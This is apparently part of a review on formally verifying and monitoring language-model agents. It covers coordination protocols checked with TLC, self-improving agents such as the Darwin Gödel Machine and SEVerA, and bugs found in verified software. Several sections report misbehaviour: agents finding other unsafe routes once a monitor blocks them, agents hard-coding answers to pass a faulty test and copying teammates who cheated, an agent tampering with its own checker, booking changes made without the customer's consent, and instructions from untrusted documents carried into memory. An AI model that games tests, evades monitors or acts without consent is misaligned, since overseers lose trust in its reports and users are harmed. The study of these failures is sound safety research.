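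Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task safely. In their review, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The review calls this effect the "verifier tax". Only one study supports it, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

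The water tank proof establishes that every permitted flow leads to a state in which the controller again has a permitted flow to choose. These monitors lack that guarantee because their rules judge one tool call at a time, so an agent can reach a point where every way of finishing the task is forbidden. Proving that a safe next action always exists would require a model of what the tools do and of how other people and agents will respond. The review found no method that combines sound guarantees with completeness, large scale, faithful specifications and useful agents.

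With several agents, the monitor's placement also matters. Suppose a company allows transfers of up to $10,000 a day and gives each of its two agents a monitor that totals only that agent's transfers. If each agent transfers $6,000, neither monitor finds a violation, although the company has exceeded its limit by $2,000. A shared monitor would catch this, but only if every transfer passes through it.

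## Experiments with model-checked coordination of language-model agents

Agents can bring one another to a halt even if every action they take is permitted. In the dining philosophers problem, philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, no forks remain and nobody ever eats. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave this problem to groups of five copies of one language model, which moved simultaneously and could not communicate. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that moved at random deadlocked in 13%.

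Gemini had no deadlocks in 20 runs once the prompt told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Three rounds of discussion before each move worked equally well, but a single round made almost no difference.

Computer scientists have known suitable rules for the dining philosophers problem for decades, but most teams of agents face tasks for which nobody has worked out rules. In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the rules, and TLC searches for a sequence of events in which they fail.

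### Writing and repairing a protocol

The model starts from a task description in English. It first writes down a topology, which lists the agents, the locks and counters they share, and the channels between them. A channel is a one-way queue of messages, and the topology fixes which labels its messages may carry. Software checks this list for mistakes, such as a channel that leads to a nonexistent agent. The model then writes a PlusCal process for each agent, and TLC checks four main properties:

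- No two agents hold the same lock.
- The agents never deadlock.
- No agent finishes while holding a lock.
- No messages remain in the channels once every agent has finished.

If TLC finds a violation, the model receives the sequence of steps that led to it and edits the PlusCal. This repeats until TLC finds no more violations. TraceFix then copies each agent's process into that agent's system prompt.

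TLC can't predict what a language model will decide, so the protocol represents each decision as a nondeterministic branch. For a reviewer who may approve a draft or ask for changes, the process contains something like this:

```
either  send(author, "approve");
or      send(author, "revise");
end either;
```

TLC explores both branches, in combination with every possible order of the other agents' steps, even if the reviewer would approve 999 drafts out of 1,000. If the reviewer later learns to be stricter, only how often each branch occurs changes, so the result still applies.

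According to Computer Things' *Nondeterminism in Formal Specification* (2024), this kind of abstraction moves the model further from the real system and makes it harder to see whether the two match. Here, they fail to match whenever the reviewer does something that isn't on the list, such as asking a question or never replying. TraceFix can reject a message with an undeclared label, but it can't make the reviewer send a message with a declared one.

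The branches also have to be in the right place. A PlusCal step runs from one label to the next, and a step that waits for a condition can happen only when the condition is true (Lamport 2009, *The PlusCal Algorithm Language*). Suppose an editor should accept a message from whichever of two writers sends one first. If each "receive" has its own label inside the `either`, the editor commits to one writer and then waits. TLC finds the case in which the editor commits to writer A while only writer B has anything to send. If both "receives" are in the same step as the `either`, the editor can take only a branch whose message has arrived. Seven of the 29 repairs that Xia and colleagues report corrected this error.

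### The analyst who left too early

Another six repairs dealt with an agent that serves several others and finishes too soon. In one task, four researchers write a survey paper with a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor-in-chief, using six locks and 17 channels. TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. Its main events were:

1. The data analyst answers one request from each researcher and finishes.
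2. The reviewer tells researcher D to revise a section.
3. Researcher D sends the analyst another request, labelled `data_ready`, and waits for the reply `figures_done`.
4. The analyst never reads the request. The reviewer waits for D's new draft, and the editor waits for the reviewer's final approval.

A test in which the reviewer approved every first draft would not have revealed the problem. In the repaired protocol, the analyst accepts requests in any order and stops only when every researcher is marked as finished. The reviewer counted approvals, which caused a similar fault and required a second repair. TLC then explored 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

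*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a language that prevents such deadlocks without any search. A designer writes one workflow for the whole team, and software derives each agent's program from it. A single agent in each loop decides whether another round follows, and the derived programs make that agent inform everyone involved. A data analyst in the revision loop would therefore know that researcher D might return.

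They proved in Lean that the programs derived from any well-typed workflow cannot deadlock, even if a language model writes the workflow during the run. The proof treats calls to language models as black boxes, so it does not cover the quality of their answers. The language also has no construct for locks, whereas TraceFix is meant for agents that compete for shared resources in an order that is not fixed in advance.

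### Forty-eight tasks

Xia and colleagues tested TraceFix on 48 tasks. They cover 16 settings, from shared software to a semiconductor plant, each at three levels of difficulty and with three to seven agents. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and repaired the protocols. Thirty of them (62.5%) passed TLC at the first attempt:

| Difficulty | Passed at first attempt | Passed after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 2 |
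| Medium | 12 | 4 |
| Hard | 4 | 12 |

No protocol needed more than four repairs. Of the 29 repairs, 20 followed a deadlock, five followed a search that TLC could not finish in time, three fixed syntax errors and one dealt with messages left in a channel. The final protocols ranged from 30 states to 7.7 million, and TLC checked each in less than a minute. Writing a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 on average.

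The nine tasks that used only locks all passed on the first attempt, including one with seven dining philosophers. Taking locks in a fixed order is a standard solution that the model already knew. Every failure was in a task that combined messages with retries, branches or multi-step exchanges.

### Four ways to run a protocol

A checked protocol helps only if the agents follow it. Xia and colleagues compared four ways of running the tasks in simulated workplaces:

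- Chat only: the agents coordinate in a shared chat room, without locks or channels.
- Prompts only: each agent gets a prompt derived from the protocol, with tools for locks and messages, but nothing checks that it uses them as the topology allows.
- Monitor: the agents also get these prompts and tools, and a monitor rejects any message or lock request outside the topology.
- Mediator: a program handles all locks and messages on the agents' behalf, so the agents cannot break the coordination rules.

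Each task ran three times in each of these ways, with two models and with zero, one or two deliberate tool failures, for a total of 3,456 runs. The table shows the results for the stronger model, gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs per row. In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress.

| Runtime | Objectives met on average | Runs meeting every objective | Deadlock or livelock | Tool calls that met a busy resource |
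|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 61.2% |
| Prompts only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% | 7.3% |
| Monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| Mediator | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks and livelocks, but it met every objective in fewer than half of its runs, and at least half left an objective unfinished without any deadlock or livelock. Xia and colleagues attribute the unfinished objectives to failed tools. An agent under the monitor can improvise when a tool fails unexpectedly, for example by retrying later, but the mediator cannot adapt, so the last few objectives often stay unfinished.

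None of the four properties checked by TLC refers to the objectives. A run that ends with every lock free and every channel empty satisfies all four, even if half the paper is unwritten. Fulton and Platzer's simulated car similarly stayed within its safety limits while falling further and further behind the car it was meant to follow.

With the weaker model, gpt-5-nano, strict enforcement became more useful. The average share of objectives met fell by about 15 percentage points with the monitor or the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points with prompts or chat alone, so the mediator overtook prompts alone. Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol with halving the drop. But the prompts-only agents also had prompts derived from the protocol, so their larger drop is better evidence that enforcement helps than that verification does.

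### Why verified protocols still failed

To isolate the effect of verification, Xia and colleagues ran a separate experiment on 15 tasks. For each task, they tested one protocol that had passed TLC and one that had failed, both under the monitor, for a total of 270 runs. The verified protocols reduced deadlock or livelock from 31.1% to 14.1% of runs and raised the average share of objectives met from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was largest when tools failed.

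In one of these pairs, the protocol that failed model checking let a developer hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and another agent hold the build server while waiting for the repository. TLC found this deadlock, but it never occurred in nine runs. The failed protocol still did worse when tools failed, meeting 79.2% of objectives after one failure and 70.8% after two, while the verified protocol met them all. The failed protocol also had a reviewer who left too early. The deadlock rate alone would not have shown the benefit of repairing the protocol.

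The verified protocols' remaining 14.1% does not contradict TLC's results, because the runs could depart from what TLC had checked in several ways.

The monitor checks which channels, labels and locks an agent uses, but not the order of its steps. If a protocol requires two agents to take lock A before lock B and one takes B first, the monitor allows it because B is a declared lock. If the other agent already holds A, each then waits for the other forever. Xia and colleagues attribute the deadlocks that remained under the monitor in the main comparison to such departures from the protocol, and suggest tracking each agent's position in its process.

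TLC also did not check liveness. Xia and colleagues left it out deliberately, since a reviewer may have good reasons to reject a draft repeatedly, and requiring every run to end would rule out legitimate protocols. But the failure rate includes livelocks, which TLC did not check for.

Each channel in the model could normally hold three messages, and TLC reported a fourth as an error. Xia and colleagues repeated the check for five hard tasks with limits of five and seven messages. Four passed again, but this adds little because a protocol that never queues a fourth message behaves the same under a higher limit. The fifth did not finish within 300 seconds at any of the three limits, so its original pass presumably relied on a tighter limit or a simpler model. An agent that sends messages more often than its process allows can also exceed a limit that the protocol stays within.

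Some repairs made the model easier to check without improving the protocol. When TLC ran out of time, the repair lowered the limit on messages or simplified how agents retry, although the simulated workplace kept the original retries. TLC's result then holds for the simplified protocol but may not cover the behaviour the task needs. In the paired experiment, verification gave no benefit on one of the tasks affected by timeouts and only a moderate benefit on another.

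### Enforcing the order of steps

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a library of the same name that enforces step order for a single agent by offering the model only the tools allowed in the current state of its protocol. The library rejects a protocol in advance if any state has no route to a final state. This prevents the agent from getting stuck, as it can when a monitor eventually forbids every way forward, provided that the necessary tools and people respond.

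Sikaroudi tested it on simulated airline customer service, where the agent must get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. The simulated customers pressured the agent with replies such as "just do it and stop asking".

| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |
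| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |

The differences in tasks passed are not statistically significant. The zero violation counts follow from the design, because the software that unlocks the booking tools and the software that counts violations both look for "yes", "yep" or "yeah". A customer who said "yes, but not that one" would unlock the tools.

The benchmark missed most of the violations because it checked whether the bookings ended up as expected, but not whether the user had consented to the changes. In the first set of runs with Haiku, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks and still received full marks in eight of them.

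### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also follow every coordination rule and still cheat on the work itself. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how such cheating spreads, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, where each agent was counted once per round it took part in. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. Their instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required them to report any task they could not complete as specified. A cheating agent might write a program that recognises the faulty test's input and returns the expected wrong answer.

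When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Of the lone agents given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it.

Seeing a successful cheat had a much larger effect. Once the team's shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. The models' weights never changed, so the agents adapted entirely through what they read.

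To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without a label showing whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. Of the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was only 12% after those rounds.

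The network figures are weaker causal evidence than the experiments in which Vaid changed only what the record showed, because most agents' exposure depended on how the agents around them had behaved. The spread of cheating also depended on the task, as none of the 3,055 agents working on a second problem cheated.

Results also differed by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) also found that cheating passes between agents, but their models ranked differently.

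### Adding cheating to the model

All of Vaid's agents could have cheated while following a protocol that TLC had passed. A dishonest program travels through the same channel as an honest one, under the same label. To let TLC examine cheating, a modeller has to list it as a possible choice:

```
either  work := "honest";
or      work := "cheat";
end either;
accepted := PassesVisibleTests(work);
```

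The modeller also has to add an invariant, such as that accepted work is always honest. If the model includes the faulty test, TLC finds a violation almost immediately, because an agent can choose to cheat and still pass. The modeller would then learn of the problem with the acceptance rule before running any agents.

One repair is to add a reviewer who rejects cheats. In the model, the reviewer can read the variable `work`, but a real reviewer sees only a program and has to judge whether it is honest, which requires a definition of cheating. Vaid counted a program as a cheat if it named specific test inputs, for example, but not if it used a general formula that happened to fit the visible tests. In the first experiment, only 78% of the programs flagged by Vaid's automatic detector were really cheats. After revision, the figure was at least 99.4% in the next six experiments.

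Accurate detection still did not stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so the invariant was almost always satisfied. But 172 agents then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of them cheated too.

A stronger invariant that no agent ever cheats is false in this model under any protocol, because every agent can take the second branch. TLC also does not track how often agents take each branch, so it cannot detect cheating becoming more common.

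A protocol can still control what agents see. TLC could check, for example, that no agent ever reads another agent's rejected program. Experiments would have to test whether hiding rejected cheats reduces cheating, and Vaid leaves that to future research.

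## Experiments with verified self-improving agents

In Vaid's experiments, the agents adapted through what they read, while the programs that ran them stayed the same. A self-improving agent also changes its own program, for example its prompts, its tools or the order in which it tries things. Each change may help or harm, so the agent needs a way to decide which to keep.

### From proofs to tests

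Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed keeping only changes that come with a proof. A Gödel machine has one part that deals with the world and another that searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms about the hardware, the machine's initial code, its environment and its utility function, such as the total reward it can expect in its remaining lifetime. It looks for a replacement program together with a proof of this inequality:

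utility of switching to the replacement now > utility of carrying on with the current program

When the machine finds such a proof, it runs the replacement, which may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

"Carrying on" includes continuing to search, so the inequality compares the replacement with everything the search might find later. Suppose the machine has 1,000,000 steps left and earns one point every 100 steps. A replacement that takes 1,000 steps to install and then earns one point every 50 steps would bring in 19,980 points instead of 10,000. The proof must also show that waiting for a better replacement would not be worth more than 19,980 points. Schmidhuber concludes that every switch is globally optimal if the axioms are consistent, but this holds in the real world only if the axioms are also true.

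Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove from its axioms in the time available. Löb's theorem is a further obstacle if the replacement will also act on proofs.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) keeps the idea of a program that edits itself but replaces the proofs with tests, because most changes to an AI agent cannot be proved beneficial in practice. For example, whether a coding agent gains from a new testing tool depends on the task and on how the agent's language model responds to the tool. A proof would need axioms that predict that response.

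The system started with a simple coding agent that used a fixed language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent examined logs of its own test runs, chose a feature to add and edited its own code. The system tested the new agent on a coding benchmark and added it to the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

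The success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which consists of problems in real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had added tools for viewing files by line and replacing short pieces of text, and had learned to make several attempts and pick the best. The agents improved less when the original agent made all the edits, or when the system kept only the latest version. With a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

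*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several related systems, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. None of these scores shows that a new version still does everything the old one could. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give a condition for this kind of change to raise the average reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Let Z be the current failure rate, L the amount that better results on failed tasks add to the average, and δ a limit on the average change in reward on tasks that used to succeed. Then:

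change in average reward ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

If the agent fails 40% of the time and δ is 0.05, the losses are at most 0.03. Raising the reward on failed tasks by an average of 0.1 adds 0.04, so the net gain is at least 0.01.

Their validation rule estimates these quantities from sampled tasks and allows for error. As with Scrivens's gates, the risks of the separate steps must add up to a small total. Because the rule always reserves room for the largest permitted loss, it cannot approve any candidate once the average reward is high enough. With a failure rate of 10%, a δ of 0.05 and an error allowance of 0.02, that limit is 0.935. Measuring each candidate's actual losses can raise the limit. But the guarantee concerns average reward, and an agent can improve its average while breaking a rule it used to obey.

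### A contract for every call

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, brought proofs back for a different purpose. Their system doesn't try to prove that a new agent is better than the old one. It proves that the agent obeys a specification on every valid input, then uses tests to choose among the agents that pass. It works in four stages:

1. A language model called the planner proposes guarded calls to other models.
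2. The planner writes an agent program that uses these calls, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.
3. The verifier checks the guarded calls and the whole program. If a check fails, the planner tries again.
4. Where the models' parameters are accessible, training adjusts them to improve the agent's results.

The system repeats this up to ten times, giving the planner the cases where earlier agents did badly, and returns the verified agent with the highest score.

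A guarded call has a contract, which states what the output must satisfy. It asks the model for up to five outputs and returns the first that meets the contract. If none does, it runs a fallback, a piece of ordinary code that the verifier has already proved to meet the contract. Here is a guarded call to a small neural network that must return a number between l and u:

```
boundedParam(l, u):               (requires l <= u)
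    repeat up to 5 times:
        y := network(l, u)
        if l <= y and y <= u, return y
    return min(max(l, y), u)
```

With limits of 0.5 and 0.8, the call returns 0.62 if the network produces 0.62, and 0.8 if the network produces 3 every time. The proof covers two cases, one where the output passed the check and one where the last line forced it into the range. Neither case depends on the network's parameters, so the contract holds whatever their values. Retraining can therefore change the returned number without invalidating the proof.

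The verifier can then use the contract to prove something about the whole program. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to recover a formula from noisy data. For x between 0 and 1 the result must be at least x^0.8, and for x above 1 it must be at least √x. The planner proposed this program, here without its special case for x ≤ 0:

```
a := boundedParam(1, 1.5)
d := boundedParam(0.5, 0.8)
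return a * x^d
```

For x between 0 and 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger power, so d ≤ 0.8 ensures x^d is at least x^0.8. For x above 1, d ≥ 0.5 ensures x^d is at least √x. Multiplying by a cannot lower the result, because a is at least 1. The program therefore meets its specification before, during and after training. Training produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, very close to the true formula, √(1.23x). The verifier had rejected another candidate, a straight line ax + b with a and b between 0 and 1, which would return 0 everywhere if both were 0.

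### Results and baselines

Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on three other kinds of task:

- In the Dafny tasks, the agent adds annotations that help the verifier prove a program correct. It must not change the program itself.
- In the mathematics task, it turns a word problem into a formula that obeys a given grammar.
- In the tool-use tasks, it handles requests from simulated customers. Every tool call must follow company policy, such as rules on refunds.

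The Dafny tasks used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the others used Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The earlier methods in the table are a hand-built agent for Dafny, CRANE, which restricts a model's output during generation, and Agent-C, which checks tool calls against policy. Each cell gives the success rate, with the violation rate in brackets.

| Task | Model alone | Earlier method | Same search without constraints | SEVerA |
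|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny: HumanEvalDafny | 73.7% (8.1%) | 86.9% (4.0%) | 84.8% (5.1%) | 97.0% (0%) |
| Dafny: DafnyBench | 68.7% (10.3%) | 81.6% (8.2%) | 79.2% (7.9%) | 89.1% (0%) |
| Mathematics: GSM-Symbolic | 38.3% (10.6%) | 44.7% (2.1%) | not reported | 66.0% (0%) |
| Tool use: retail | 11.3% (76.3%) | 42.2% (0%) | 49.4% (10.3%) | 53.6% (0%) |
| Tool use: airline | 13.2% (68.4%) | 39.4% (0%) | 44.7% (25.5%) | 52.6% (0%) |

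The theorem predicts the zero violations found here, but they are weak evidence of anything further because the same kind of check both blocks bad outputs and defines a violation. The success rates are more informative, since a system can avoid violations by doing nothing. Banerjee and colleagues argue that ruling out shortcuts pushes the planner towards better programs. In the Dafny tasks, for example, a model can make a proof succeed by changing a variable's starting value. Once the contract forbids this, the planner has to find annotations that work.

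The tests with customers and word problems are small, however. The airline test has 38 tasks left after some were set aside for training and as examples for the planner. SEVerA solved 20 of them and the unconstrained search solved 17, a difference that could easily be chance. On the 47 word problems, SEVerA solved 31 and CRANE solved 21. The evidence is strongest on DafnyBench, which has about 700 test programs.

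Only the mathematics experiment retrained a language model, because Claude's parameters were not accessible and the customer conversations were so long that training would have been too expensive. On the word problems, training raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0% with no violations. Rewarding only meeting the contracts would have raised it to 55.3%, and rewarding only correct answers to 61.7%. Banerjee and colleagues also trained small networks in 35 formula-recovery tasks like the one above. SEVerA found a verified program for 33 of them, while PySR, a conventional method, violated the specification in 22.

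### What the contracts leave to trust

SEVerA's theorem assumes that its axioms are true. Users supply these axioms, such as the facts about powers in the example, along with the checking functions in the contracts. Banerjee and colleagues assume that these functions are correct and always finish. If a checker overlooked a changed starting value, an agent could cheat and every proof would still succeed. Earlier checkers that compared programs as text did miss such changes. The trusted base also includes Dafny's verifier and its translator, which turns the verified program into Python before it runs.

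A contract can require only what a program can check on a particular input and output. It can check whether a refund falls within policy, but not whether a reply will mislead the customer. It also cannot directly check whether a generated program is safe on every input, because no algorithm can decide that in general. It could require the model to supply a proof of safety with the program, but the model would then have to find one.

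The fallback must meet the contract but need not be useful. For Dafny, it returns the program without new annotations, which leaves the program unchanged but usually doesn't help to prove it. Used alone, the fallbacks succeeded in 0% to 5.4% of cases on four of the five benchmarks, and in 29.3% on DafnyBench because some programs there needed no further annotations. In the full system, the fallback supplied the final output for 2.1% of mathematics problems and 21.6% of airline tasks. Telling the model which conditions it had failed made the fallback less necessary. On HumanEvalDafny, this feedback cut its use from 9.1% to 5.1% and raised the success rate from 88.8% to 97.0%.

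### Lean agents that rewrite their own workflow

SEVerA's planner writes new agents but does not change itself. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents can rewrite more of themselves. Each agent tries to prove theorems in Lean and can edit its prompts, its tools, its proof search method and the code that decides what to edit next. The language model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro), the proof checker and the scoring software stay the same.

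An agent that edits code next to its own scoring system could cheat by tampering with the checker, as one agent did in the TLAPS-Bench tests. Li and colleagues therefore ignore an agent's own report. The fixed software rechecks each proof against the original theorem and rejects commands that could substitute a different theorem, as well as Lean keywords that let a user skip a proof. It runs the agent's code in a separate process and undoes or rejects changes to protected files. Whatever the agents do to their workflow, a theorem counts as solved only if Lean accepts its proof. This assurance depends on these protections and on Lean, which the researchers did not prove correct.

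In the main experiment, the practice problems became harder as the agents improved. At any time there were 76 of them. When every agent in a generation had solved a problem, the system could replace it, and it moved up a level once the best agent was solving at least 70% of the current one. In a second experiment the 76 problems stayed the same. Both ran for 15 generations, with at most three new agents in each. The researchers then tested selected agents on 244 other problems:

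| Agent | Solved out of 244 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 31 | 12.7% |
| Best agent with fixed practice problems | 78 | 32.0% |
| Best agent with practice problems that became harder | 110 | 45.1% |

The improvement over the starting agent is large, but the comparison between the two kinds of practice is less certain. Li and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and they tested nine agents from the main experiment but only two from the other, which gave the main experiment more chances to produce a high score. Most of the main experiment's gain came early, and one agent from the second generation already solved 38.9%.

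The successful agents mostly discovered a simple routine of writing a complete proof, running Lean, reading the errors and trying again. They also built tools to check whether the theorems they wanted to cite existed. Some agents tried to divide a theorem into smaller lemmas, but they often could not combine the proved lemmas into a full proof, and the scoring gave no credit for partial success. Goedel-Architect, a hand-designed system running on a different model, solves 99.2% of the same test set.

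### A coordination protocol that changed once

The systems described so far change single agents, but *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) lets a group of agents change its decision rule. Six evaluators, three running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, judged six proposed designs for Byzantine consensus. Each evaluator had its own concern, such as efficiency or the quality of the proofs. The group accepted none of the designs when any evaluator could veto them, and all six when it averaged the evaluators' scores.

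The evaluators then designed an intermediate rule. Among other things, it limits each evaluator's regret, the gap between its score for a design and its highest score for any design. If the efficiency evaluator's highest score is 0.9 and it gives another design 0.5, its regret for that design is 0.4. A limit of 0.3 would therefore exclude the design, however highly the other evaluators scored it. This rule accepted two designs. The evaluators next proposed new values for its settings, five of the six approved them, and the revised rule accepted three designs.

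The revision had to preserve these invariants: the group accepts only designs that meet fixed technical requirements, every decision leaves a record, the procedure finishes, and any change can be undone. People checked these by inspecting logs and running external checks, without a machine-checked proof.

The study shows little more than that such a procedure can run. It covered one run and one revision, and the reported 50% increase in accepted designs is a single extra design. Accepting more designs is not necessarily better, and the study had no independent measure of which ones deserved acceptance. All six designs met the technical requirements from the start, so the experiment never tested whether the revised rule would reject a design that did not. Nobody tried to manipulate the procedure either. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz state most of these limits themselves and call for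 repeated trials, adversarial tests and formal proofs.

### A changing part inside a fixed part

All four working systems place the part that changes inside a part that does not:

| System | What can change | What stays fixed | What the fixed part ensures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The language model, tests, archive and rule for choosing parents | New agents can still edit code |
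| SEVerA | The agent's program and its models' parameters | The specification, checkers and verifier | Every output meets the specification |
| Lean proof agents | Workflow, prompts, tools and self-editing code | Lean and the scoring software | Every theorem counted as solved has a proof |
| Coordination protocol | The settings of the decision rule | The invariants and approval procedure | Nothing proved |

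Schmidhuber's machine, by contrast, can rewrite its own proof searcher. Milawa can also replace its proof checker, within the limits of its original logic. Neither SEVerA nor the Lean agents make such changes, so their guarantees do not require a system to approve changes to its own verifier.

The fixed part protects only the properties it checks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 683 papers and concludes that harm need not begin with a bad output. Information that was legitimate in one situation can become unsafe when an agent stores it and uses it in another. Suppose a traveller tells an assistant, "Book the first flight you find, and don't ask me." The traveller means this trip only, but the assistant saves the instruction as a general preference. A month later, it books another flight without asking. The flight exists and the payment is correct,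 so a contract that checks only those details accepts the booking. To catch the mistake, the contract would also have to check where the permission came from and which trips it covered.

Such influence can stay hidden for a long time. An instruction from an untrusted document may enter an agent's memory in one session and affect its actions in another, or pass to other agents through shared notes. Selection can also cause gradual drift, because an agent that keeps whatever worked may keep a shortcut that was safe only under earlier conditions. Chen and colleagues present this as a possible mechanism and do not claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

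Repair is difficult for the same reason. Deleting the traveller's saved preference does not remove a booking routine that the assistant has since built from it. Chen and colleagues found many methods for controlling what enters an agent's memory and for blocking harmful actions, but little evidence on removing everything derived from a bad entry. They recommend continuing to test a repaired agent once it starts adapting again, to see whether the problem returns.

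## Errors found in verified systems, and what they imply for AI

A proof checker or monitor can protect a changing agent only if it works correctly and enforces the right specification. Researchers have tested how well verified software meets these conditions by looking for errors in compilers, distributed systems and cryptographic libraries. These programs change only when engineers release a new version, so they are an easier case than an agent that rewrites itself.

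### Errors at the edges of proofs

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers by compiling randomly generated programs with several of them, running the results and investigating any disagreement. They found more than 325 errors, many of them in GCC and LLVM. CompCert had errors too, but outside the part its proof covered. In about six processor-years of testing, they found no case where the proved part generated wrong code. One of the CompCert errors was in its description of the PowerPC processor, which set no upper limit on a number that the real instruction stores in 16 bits.

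Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. By reading code and running tests they found 16 errors, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The errors lay where verified code met something unverified. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, groups the failed assumptions in much the same way as this table, which adds a simple illustration of each:

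| Location | Assumption that failed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the program and the operating system | The network and disk behave as the proof's model describes | The model delivers each message once, but the real network delivers a second copy |
| Specification | It requires what users need | Users expect a payment to happen at most once, but the specification allows repeats |
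| Auxiliary tools | A report of success means that the verifier finished its work | The verifier crashes, and the script that called it reports success |

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months, looking specifically for errors in the verified protocols, and found no errors in those protocols. Their study is often cited as a warning about verification, but Faria (2017) pointed safety engineers to this result, which is also one of its main findings.

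Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified code. Cryspen replied that nobody had found an error in the verified code. Both statements can be true because only part of each library is verified, but attackers can also target the rest.

Any of the assumptions in the table can also become false after the proof is finished. If an agent learns to batch its requests, a batch may exceed a limit in the shim that no single request reached. CCF's vote-counting code likewise worked until its developers let the group's membership change.

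### What Amazon needed besides TLA+

Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) report that Amazon's engineers began using TLA+ in 2011 on the designs of critical cloud services. TLC, the TLA+ model checker, found that the replication design of the DynamoDB database could lose data after a particular sequence of failures and recoveries. The shortest run that exposed the error had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it.

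Newcombe and colleagues found TLA+ unsuitable for another kind of failure, in which feedback keeps a large system slow long after the cause has gone. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. A short outage leaves a backlog, so answers arrive after the clients have given up waiting, and each client resends its request. The server now receives 160 requests a second, so the backlog grows and answers keep arriving late. No step breaks the protocol, and a model that leaves out load and timing can't reveal the problem. Adaptive agents could easily create such loops, for example if many clients abandon one service at the same time and overload the next.

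Ten years later, *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes a much wider collection of methods. Alongside TLA+, Amazon uses P, a language for describing a system as a set of state machines. Property-based tests run real code on many generated inputs and check that a stated rule holds each time. Engineers also inject faults and simulate sequences of events. The tests and injected faults can reveal a mismatch between the design and the code, which TLC cannot do when it checks only the design.

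TLA+ has sometimes been more useful as documentation than for model checking. Brooker (2024) quotes an Amazon team for whom its role as precise documentation "was perhaps the most useful". Engineers who later change a protocol can use an up-to-date specification to see what they might break.

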